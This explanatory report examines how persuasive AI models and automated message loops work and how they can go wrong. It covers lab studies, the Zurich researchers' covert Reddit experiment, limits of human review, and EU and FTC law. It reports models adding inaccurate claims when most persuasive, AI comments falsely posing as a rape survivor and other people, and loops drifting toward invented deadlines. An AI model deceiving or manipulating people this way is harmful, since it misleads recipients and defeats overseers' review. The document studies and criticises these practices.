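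By this standard, 81% of all claims were accurate. Accuracy was lower where the models were most persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted for facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. With the same prompt, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The prompt had asked for high-quality facts, so this is another case of an innocent instruction having a harmful result. One plausible explanation is that a model runs out of solid facts about, say, British housing policy and adds doubtful ones when it has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes.

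Choosing the best of 12 replies lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 percentage points. This is drift, because nobody had asked for false claims. The drop is small, but it came from a single round of selection, with a reward model trained on real people's responses. Imitation raised accuracy by 4.9 points, perhaps because many of the conversations came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the ones that imitated it.

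The researchers also looked at 500 conversations that combined the most persuasive models, prompts and training. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average conversation. That is about six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

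### Do the false claims do the persuading?

Inaccurate claims might persuade people because they can be more dramatic than the truth. Or packing many claims into a message might make it both more persuasive and less accurate, without the inaccuracies themselves persuading anyone.

Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model given the normal prompt, which asked for facts. The deceptive version was, if anything, 0.73 points less persuasive. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1.7 to +0.3, so the fabrications didn't add much persuasive effect.

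But the model barely followed the instruction. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra false claim in every four conversations of ten claims each. Even if a false claim persuaded people three times as much as a true one, the extra persuasion would average about 0.15 points, too little for this comparison to detect. A better test would give people the same argument and vary only whether its figures are real or invented.

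Other results also support the hitchhiking explanation. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, described below, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

If that is right, honesty should make a chatbot only slightly less persuasive in this setting. Removing all six or seven false claims from one of the most persuasive conversations would reduce its 16-point effect by about 2 points, at 0.3 points per claim, and replacing them with true ones might not reduce it at all. Honesty hurt the courtroom prosecutor much more, but a chatbot arguing about housing isn't limited to a fixed list of evidence and can look for more true facts.

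Hitchhiking also means that an overseer can't rely on the results to expose false claims. A loop that rewards changes of opinion doesn't favor false claims over true ones, but it doesn't filter them out either.

### Against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against people. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The experts included debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and canvassers from a British fundraising company. The best of them could win £1,000. The debaters also helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

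| Persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters feedback similar to that in a message loop. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's views, practise against the AI, and read what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

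The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. An organisation worried about accuracy could impose a similar limit and have about a third as many claims to check.

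Without a limit, nobody can review such replies one by one. The earlier study of 19 models produced 668,823 messages. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need almost three years of full-time work, and participants would have to wait while each reply was reviewed. Review before deployment would have to cover the prompt, the reward model and a sample of test conversations instead.

The people in the conversation can't be expected to catch inaccurate claims either. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims made people feel they had learned something just as often as accurate ones did. For a pharmacy or a campaign, few complaints are therefore poor evidence that messages are true, at least when recipients can't easily check them.

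In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers whose company had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The sums were tiny and came from the researchers, so the result may not apply to larger donations from people's own money.

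Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about political issues. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people who had talked to the AI or the canvassers were no more generous with a new £1 than anyone else.

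### Against campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with advertisements, which are the main way campaigns persuade people. In two experiments with 19,145 Americans, chatbots argued about the minimum wage or college fees for illegal immigrants. On immigration, the chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but the estimate for the video came from an earlier experiment and was adjusted for differences between the participants.

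In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). These models are about a year old.

Chen and colleagues used the same fact-heavy prompt as the *Levers* study and found no overall benefit. The prompt seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. In their analysis of 4,790 conversations, naming sources and figures had no clear relationship with persuasion. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest relationship. This analysis can't establish causes, because a model may suggest a petition only to people who already seem convinced. Still, the results give reason to doubt that every loop will end up producing dense facts. A loop built on another model, or tested on other issues, might produce a different style with different faults, so an overseer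 would have to repeat the checks after changing models.

The comparison between chatbots and videos is also uneven. A typical chat lasted seven turns, with the chatbot writing about 600 to 750 words, and everyone in the experiment had agreed to take part. A campaign can show a video to millions of people who never asked for it.

### Eight weeks of hints

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant looked for natural openings to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Another group used the normal assistant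 and then had a single, openly persuasive chat on the subject.

The eight weeks of hints moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single chat moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shift was 1 percentage point for the hints, which could be chance, and 21 points for the chat.

The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the first group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, and the figure reached 60%. They had also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chosen an issue that fits easily into talk about jobs and money.

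Lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. If the 40% who saw nothing didn't change at all, the effect on the rest was still only about 0.057 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open chat. A passing remark is presumably much weaker than an argument. Timing also matters, since the researchers measured the effect of the open chat immediately. If it faded as quickly as the effects of the chats in the *Levers* study, about 0.14 would be left after a month, still four times the effect of the hints.

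A second model checked whether each mention of basic income seemed natural or forced, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced. This review before sending selected for remarks that people wouldn't notice. A company that asks its reviewers to remove anything "pushy" could get the same result by accident.

Effects this small also make it hard to tell which messages work better. If an automated loop compared two sets of hints, one of them twice as effective as the hints in this trial, it would need about 5,600 people for eight weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes the same precision as the trial. Outside the laboratory, such a loop will therefore tend to learn from clicks, replies or donations rather than changes of opinion.

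### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. Simon cites almost the same figures as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become, but the calculation behind them makes that less clear.

The researchers spent $199.74 on Facebook-style advertisements inviting people to chat and got 55 conversations. Including about five cents per conversation for running the model, each one cost $3.68. Their earlier experiment had found that a chat increased support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points after five weeks. Dividing $3.68 by 0.05 gives $74 per person persuaded. Recruiting people on Prolific instead lowered that figure to $48.

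For videos, the researchers assumed a cost of 5 cents per view and an effect only 1% as large as in the experiment, because people are less attentive at home. This was the lowest estimate among the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would reduce the cost of video persuasion from $100 to about $7. But they assumed that the chatbot would work as well on the public as it had in the experiment. If its effect also shrank to 14%, chatbot persuasion would cost roughly $340 to $530. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends almost entirely on these assumptions, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have overestimated the chatbot.

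The model accounted for only five cents of the $3.68, so a free one would save a campaign just over 1%. Almost all the rest was spent on getting people's attention. Even when the researchers offered $1 for a chat, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that traditional campaigning was much easier to expand than chatbot conversations.

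### The 2026 midterms

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued two weeks after the US midterm elections that there was no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this money but lost badly, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli reasons that if AI messages were changing many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than their polls.

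This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect. It can't rule out a small one, because many other things influence elections, and polls would already include voters whom the advertisements had persuaded earlier. An AI-generated video may also be only a cheaper way to make an ordinary advertisement. The spending shows that campaigns used AI to produce content, but not that they used it to find out what persuades people.

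Chatbots that text voters are closer to the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, Ace Parsi, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used such chatbots so that voters would feel heard. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If every reply led to a conversation with a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the campaign would persuade about 85 people for every 100,000 it texted. That could matter in a very close race, but it is much smaller than the effects in the experiments.

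Writing for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, but stresses how little anyone knows about current abilities. Linch's view of persuasion also includes relationship-building, mass persuasion and shaping what people pay attention to. A ten-minute chat with a stranger doesn't test any of these well.

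### Swarms, and whether anyone has closed the loop

AI accounts that post where people already read might reach those who are hard to draw into a chat. Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2026 that swarms of such accounts could test and spread messages by themselves. The swarms would be running a message loop against the public, without a company reviewing the texts or recipients agreeing to take part. The cost estimates for chatbots don't apply directly to these swarms, and Chen and colleagues acknowledged that flooding social media might be cheaper than conversation.

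A swarm would still face some of the same limits. In the *Levers* study, written messages persuaded people less than conversations did, even though participants were paid to read 200-word messages. A swarm could measure likes and replies but could rarely measure whether anyone had changed their mind, so it would probably get better at attracting attention before it got better at persuading people. Attracting attention could still be harmful, as the invented figures in Qwen's simulated social media posts suggest.

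Documented influence operations have mostly struggled to find an audience. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, which was published in 2024 and covered five cases. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. In many operations, ChatGPT wrote replies to the operators' own posts because nobody else was replying. These replies would also ruin the data for a learning loop, which would be measuring engagement that the operation itself had produced. However, the models of 2024 were much weaker, and these are only the operations that OpenAI discovered. Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders cites more recent reports that covert operations now use AI for two-way conversations.

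None of these examples shows that the operators ran a message loop, since an operation can produce thousands of posts without learning anything from them. The closest political example may be the texting services described in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Their bots talk to thousands of voters at once, record what each wants from a politician, and use the answers to shape later campaign messages. But learning that voters in one town care about roads is more like running an opinion poll than an A/B test. To close the loop, the software would also have to measure which message about roads worked best and rewrite the others to match. In commerce, PAME-AI and Meta's new advertising tool are closer to this than anything publicly known from politics.

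A campaign that wanted to build such a loop could easily write the messages, but it would have more trouble getting data that link messages to changes of opinion. Groups that have such data are careful with them. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the study of expert persuaders, doesn't share transcripts with outsiders, partly because anyone with both the transcripts and the results could train a more persuasive model. But campaigns and platforms can collect their own data, and researchers have already covertly tested AI-written comments on Reddit users.

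## The Reddit experiment: human review before posting

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on the Reddit debating forum r/ChangeMyView without telling them. The researchers said they had checked every comment by hand, yet in some comments the AI falsely claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment in March, after it had ended, and told users about it on April 26 in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

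### Sixteen drafts for every reply

The researchers' anonymous draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes an automated pipeline. A model first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, and software randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the writing models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a version of GPT-4o wrote the replies after training on comments that had changed people's minds.

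The pipeline wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. An LLM judge compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then posted the winner after a random delay of between ten minutes and three hours.

The draft describes no step in which users' reactions changed later replies, so this was not a complete message loop. But choosing one reply from 16 selects strongly for whatever the judge prefers. If one candidate in 20 claimed a personal experience and the judge always preferred such candidates, 56% of the winners would make such a claim. The judge's actual preferences are unknown because the public archive contains only the winners.

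### How many minds changed

Posters on r/ChangeMyView award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts, excluded those that were later deleted, and calculated how often their replies to the remaining 478 earned a delta.

| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
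| Model trained on past successes | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The personalised replies did about as well as the top 1% of regular commenters. They did only 1.2 points better than the generic replies, far less than the standard error of about four points. The profiles that the researchers had built without people's permission therefore had no clear effect.

The comparison with human users is less convincing. It includes anyone who replied to a post, regardless of effort, while the AI wrote 16 drafts each time. Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, also objects that the researchers dropped deleted posts, which made up more than half of the total. If people were more likely to keep a post after a persuasive reply, this would make the AI look better. Munger, who runs online field experiments, thinks this could explain the whole effect, but that seems too strong.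 Assuming three groups of equal size, the AI earned about 70 deltas. Even if it would have earned none on the deleted posts, its success rate would be 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. For the model trained on past successes, however, the rate would fall to about 4%, close to the human rate.

Munger also writes that the researchers found invented stories to be more effective than the truth, but the draft doesn't report that comparison. A rough test would be to check whether comments with invented identities received more deltas than the others, although the two kinds probably appeared on different topics.

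### What the reviewers checked for

The researchers told the moderators that they had "manually reviewed each comment posted to ensure they were not harmful". But their study plan, which Munger quotes, required a review "before or shortly after" publication, so some users could have read a comment before a reviewer did. The draft's diagram of the pipeline shows no review between the tournament and posting.

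The reviewers' workload can't explain what they let through. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the moderators counted about 1,700 comments. Over four months, that is about 14 a day, which a reviewer spending three minutes on each could have checked in 42 minutes a day.

Invented identities were also too common to be an oversight. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. The writer claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession or background, in 43% of the comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors.

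Most invented details were presumably duller than the ones reported in the news. In one of Jaidka and Ahmed's examples, a comment includes the claim "I work in tech" and describes construction workers the account has met. A reviewer looking for harmful text would have no reason to stop at that claim. But a reviewer could tell it was false without knowing anything about the recipient, because a language model has no job and has never met anyone. Judging "Final step from your visit" in the prescription trials required knowledge of the recipient. A rule against claims of personal experience would have caught both this comment and the rape survivor's story.

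The plan had nearly the opposite rule, under which reviewers were to delete any comment that was ethically problematic or that said an AI had written it. The researchers believed that the study would not work if users knew about the AI. Most likely, so many false identities got through because a made-up life seemed like part of the design once an account had to pass as a person. The researchers haven't explained their decisions on individual comments, however.

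Their public defence also suggests that they judged comments by the position each one supported. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) quotes them as saying that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions". That is debatable, since one account argued that a conspiracy theory about the September 11 attacks had some merit. More importantly, a comment from an invented survivor can support a reasonable position and still persuade readers partly through the false identity, because they give it extra weight when they think the writer lived through the events.

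References to studies, laws and other outside sources were even more common than personal stories, appearing in 75% of comments. Jaidka and Ahmed recorded whether a comment cited something but not whether the citation was accurate, and the researchers don't mention checking facts in their descriptions of the review.

### The other review

A university ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024, before the experiment began. The draft says the committee approved the study. According to the university's account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. The researchers informed nobody until they had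 finished, and they broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI.

According to the moderators, the committee had considered arguments based on people's values, but the researchers then switched to personalised arguments and a specially trained model without asking it again. Approval offers little protection if the pipeline can change afterwards, as some of Meta's advertisers also found.

In their instructions to the model that profiled users, the researchers falsely claimed that these people had given informed consent. This was one of the worst problems, and reviewing the comments couldn't have revealed it. Anyone who approves messages from a pipeline should therefore read its instructions too, including those for models that never write to the public.

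The university formally warned the lead researcher but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the findings were too important to suppress. After the moderators went public, the researchers apologised, decided not to publish, and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands.

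### Consent

The researchers argued that they could not have asked for consent. Earlier studies had mostly used paid participants who knew they were in an experiment, and people may react differently when they don't suspect that anyone is trying to influence them. Since real propagandists don't ask for consent, a study of consenting participants might underestimate or overestimate the danger. They thought the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

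Critics replied that a study's value doesn't entitle researchers to use people without asking. The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants are providing a service and have to know about the risks, even when these are low. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that deception can be justified in research with high social value, but that researchers should involve the communities they study in planning it. The moderators say they would have refused. That may be why nobody asked them, but a likely refusal is a poor reason to go ahead without asking.

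The harm also went beyond the people who received replies. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether users will still trust that they are talking to people and whether the forum can work if they don't. Consent from individual posters would not have resolved this concern, because thousands of others read the same threads.

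The secrecy also probably added little realism. People on r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to argue with them, and a propagandist would rarely find such a willing audience. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, researchers later hid political arguments in a chatbot that their participants used, and found a very small effect. Joining a study might have changed how the participants behaved, but the experiment shows that researchers can test covert persuasion without using strangers on a public forum. The moderators made a similar point about OpenAI, which had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were.

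Message loops also raise the question of consent, usually in a milder form. A patient loses little when a pharmacy randomly sends one of two honest reminders, and few people would expect the pharmacy to ask first. But a loop that explores also sends messages whose effects nobody knows, and sometimes ones that a reviewer found doubtful. The pharmacy could try those messages only on volunteers who have agreed to receive experimental texts and will learn afterwards what was tested. The results would come more slowly and from a less typical group of patients, but that seems acceptable to avoid misleading the others.

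### How much can a careful reader notice?

According to the draft, users of r/ChangeMyView never raised concerns that the accounts were using AI. But some may have suspected this and kept quiet. The forum's rules seem to discourage such accusations, since the moderators had to explain that Rule 3 didn't prevent people from discussing the fake accounts under their announcement.

Reddit's own systems did better, shadow-banning 21 of the researchers' initial 34 accounts within two weeks. Shadow-banned accounts could still post, but other users couldn't see their comments. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. It hasn't said exactly how, but a platform can detect patterns across many comments that a person reading one comment can't.

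A reviewer in a message loop already knows that the text comes from AI, but still has to notice whether it misleads. The evidence on how well people do this is discouraging. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were inaccurate. Those people were recipients with no fact-checking tools, so a trained reviewer with a list of verified facts should do better. Reviewing only the messages expected to perform best wouldn't help, because experts are poor at predicting which ones will.

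A large field trial gives some idea of how people supervise an AI as part of a busy job. It concerns customer service rather than persuasive messages, and the workers stepped into live chats instead of approving texts in advance. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024. About half of the workers supervised an AI agent that handled simple requests, and answered harder requests themselves. They could take over at any time, and software alerted them when a chat seemed to be going wrong.

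The agent made chats shorter, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the chats it was allowed to handle. When the software called in a worker because the agent couldn't solve a problem, the worker generally preserved the quality of the service. When it did so because the customer was already annoyed, the worker was less successful, wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, before the customer became too frustrated, had better results.

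Pay may have contributed. Workers earned a bonus for quality on chats they handled entirely themselves, but for chats suitable for the agent, they were apparently paid by volume, whoever did the work. This can't explain why they tried harder with technical problems than with angry customers, since the pay was the same for both. But it could help explain why workers who supervised the agent gave more attention to their other chats. A company that pays message reviewers for each approval, or judges them by how fast they clear the queue, should expect careless approvals.

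The trial lasted 17 days, so it provides little evidence about whether supervisors become less careful after months of seeing the system work well. A message reviewer could easily become less careful too, particularly if obvious falsehoods disappear after the first few rounds and nearly every draft looks fine. Comparing the reviewer's catch rates in the first and sixth months would show whether this is happening.

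### Two hundred messages a round

Suppose a pharmacy's pipeline writes 200 variants a round and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take ten hours, while the pipeline might write the next 200 in minutes. If the reviewer has two hours, each message gets 36 seconds. The pharmacy could instead review a sample, the list of persuasion strategies or the trend across rounds. The times below are rough assumptions, apart from the three minutes per item.

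| What people review | Time per round | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every text | 10 hours | Claims that can't be judged from the wording, and anything the review rules permit |
| A random 20 texts | 1 hour | Nine out of ten misleading texts, on average |
| A list of ten strategies | 30 minutes, and only when the list changes | False sentences within an approved strategy |
| Trends in a model's labels, with 40 labels checked by hand | 2 hours | Faults that were there from the start, and any that nobody thought to label |

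Of these methods, only reading every text can stop a particular bad message before anyone receives it. The Zurich researchers say they did this, but it didn't stop the false identities because their rules didn't treat those as a fault. A written rule that every claim must be true would have been more useful than extra time, both there and in the partner's review of the prescription messages.

Reviewing a sample helps estimate how common a problem is but removes little of it. If ten of the 200 messages are misleading, a random sample of 20 contains one of them on average, and there is a 34% chance that it contains none. Even a reviewer who caught every misleading message in the sample would remove only a tenth of the total on average, far below the half needed to stop drift in the pharmacy example. Sampling works better if a single misleading message sends the whole batch back. About two thirds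 of such batches would be returned, which would also delay the many honest messages in them.

Reviewing strategies is quick, and it can prevent whole categories of message. But a strategy can look harmless on a list. "Share a relevant personal experience" is good advice for a human volunteer, but an AI has no such experience and would have to lie. A reviewer should ask what facts each strategy requires and whether the system has them. For example, social comparison requires data about other people, and urgency requires a real deadline.

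Trends can reveal slow changes that no single message would show. Each round, a model can label all 200 drafts for features such as deadlines, claims about other people or appeals to fear, and a reviewer can watch the totals. If invented deadlines rise from 5% of drafts to 10%, the reviewer can find out why. But a trend doesn't reveal a fault that stays constant. If 43% of the Reddit comments had claimed a false identity every month, the trend would have been flat. The reviewer also needs an acceptable level for each label, which should be zero for invented identities.

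Labels are less reliable for emotional manipulation than for plain facts. In Jaidka and Ahmed's study, the labelling model and one of the two human raters agreed least on whether a comment replaced reasoning with emotion. The raters tended to flag emotional comments more than the model did. The researchers tested the final labelling instructions on the same examples they had used to improve them, so they describe the reported accuracy as an upper limit. They couldn't tell which model or condition had produced a comment, because the archive didn't record this. A pharmacy that wants to trace a rise to its cause would need to record the model, the instructions and the round for every draft.

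A reviewer can cover every text faster by checking claims instead of messages, because many of the 200 variants will repeat the same few statements in different words. If the variants contain 20 different claims, a model can list them and a person can spend 15 minutes checking each one. That takes five hours instead of ten and allows time to look things up. In the next round, the person only needs to check new claims. They would still have to read some complete messages, because the model might fail to list a claim, and a text can mislead by omission or frighten people without claiming anything.

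The pharmacy can also review winning messages a second time. A bandit eventually sends most recipients one of a few winners, so a reviewer could spend half an hour on each before it goes beyond the test group. The reviewer should ask why the message won, which nobody could know at the first review. This second review comes too late for the people in the test, who would number 20,000 with 200 variants and 100 recipients each, but a large chain might send the winner to millions.

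## Legal and provider rules when no person chose the misleading wording

The Zurich researchers said they had read every comment, so it was clear who had let the false identities through. But a message loop can send a false message that nobody requested, wrote or read before it went out. Suppose a chain of private clinics uses a loop to get more people who have reserved a health check to confirm their place and pay the €90 fee. A manager asks for more confirmations, and a reviewer approves a list of strategies that includes reminding people of deadlines. After a few rounds, the bandit algorithm is sending most people "Final step: confirm today or lose your place". The clinics hold every place for two weeks, so the message is false. In the loop's own test, 12% of recipients confirmed after this message, compared with 10% after an honest reminder.

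### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain manipulative and deceptive uses of AI since February 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban applies only if all of these are true:

- Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
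- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers both the clinics, which use the AI system, and the company that supplied it. The invented deadline looks like a deceptive technique, which the guidelines describe as presenting false or misleading information in a way that undermines people's free choice.

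The European Commission says that the ban also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, although the word "purposefully" seems to require a person with a purpose. In its examples, which resemble a message loop, a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn deceptive ones simply because they improve its performance.

Under the guidelines, a system that incidentally produces false information may fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if nobody uses it in a sensitive area such as health or elections. The clinics could argue that the model made up the deadline by accident. That may be true of the first draft, but the loop then sent the message to more and more people because it worked. The guidelines don't cover this situation, but the false deadline becomes harder to call incidental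 each time the loop keeps the message for another round.

The clinics also can't defend themselves by showing that nobody wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, because having that effect is enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and that lawmakers added "effect" later. The "objective" can also be the system's rather than a person's.

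A technique causes material distortion if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. It is usually hard to prove that a message changed anybody's decision, but here the loop has already tested this. If the test was large enough, and the messages differed only in the deadline, about two more people in every 100 confirmed because of it. The result that made the loop favour the message would therefore help a regulator prove its effect. The clinics could still argue that the impairment was minor, but the European Commission counts knowing one's options as part of an informed decision, and the message hid the option of deciding next week.

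### Why the harm threshold excludes most marketing

The clinics' best defence is that the harm wasn't significant. The European Commission considers physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and looks at how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. If the clinics sent the message to 100,000 people, about 2,000 extra people would pay a total of €180,000. But each of them would lose at most €90 and would get a health check for it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the effects on individuals should also be "material and significant in each case", so many small losses probably don't add up to significant harm.

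The same wording could lead to a different answer in other circumstances. If the place were for a €6,000 treatment that people bought on credit, or if a patient cancelled an urgent appointment elsewhere to keep it, the harm could well be significant. Repeated messages matter too, because *Recital 29*, an explanatory paragraph in the act's preamble (on the European Commission's website), includes harms that accumulate over time. A developer who supplies the same loop to many businesses can't tell from the texts alone which of them might fall under the ban.

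The recital also states that common and legitimate practices in fields such as advertising aren't in themselves manipulative if they comply with the law, so it wouldn't protect a false deadline that breaks consumer law. Still, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, concludes that the threshold is high and parts of it are very subjective.

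A neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or particular social or economic circumstances. It also requires significant harm, but a regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision. The ban could apply if the clinics' loop learned that the false deadline worked best on people over 80 and sent it mostly to them. The European Commission accepts that harm that is minor for most people can be significant for a vulnerable group. Loneliness isn't a listed vulnerability, but Article 5(1)(a) may cover its exploitation.

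The guidelines don't automatically treat a system's accidental bias against poorer people as exploitation. But they do if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against these people and that significant harm is likely, and fails to correct it. A company that finds such a pattern while monitoring its loop therefore has to act on it.

### Changes and enforcement up to December 2026

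*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe, the amendments gave companies more time to meet the duties for high-risk systems but didn't suspend or delay the existing bans. On December 2, new bans took effect for AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Neither ban concerns persuasive messages.

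National authorities enforce the bans on AI practices, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Those powers target the companies that make the models, so they would hardly help with one clinic's text message.

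Authorities have given little sign yet of how they will apply the ban on manipulation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) is about OpenAI and Anthropic, not marketing. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "significant harm" means.

### Consumer law

Consumer law covers the clinics' message much more easily. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. It set out its test for deception in a policy statement (FTC, 1983) and restated it in 2016 (FTC, 2016). A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

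If the clinics were American, the FTC would have a strong case. "Lose your place" is an express claim, and the FTC presumes that such claims are material. It doesn't have to prove that the message deceived anyone or that anyone intended it to, although evidence of intent can help establish that a claim was material. The loop's results would also help, since the false deadline got more people to pay.

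The FTC also sets no separate threshold for serious harm. It considers consumers injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception. The clinics couldn't fix the message by explaining the two-week period on the payment page, because a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the customer later learns the truth.

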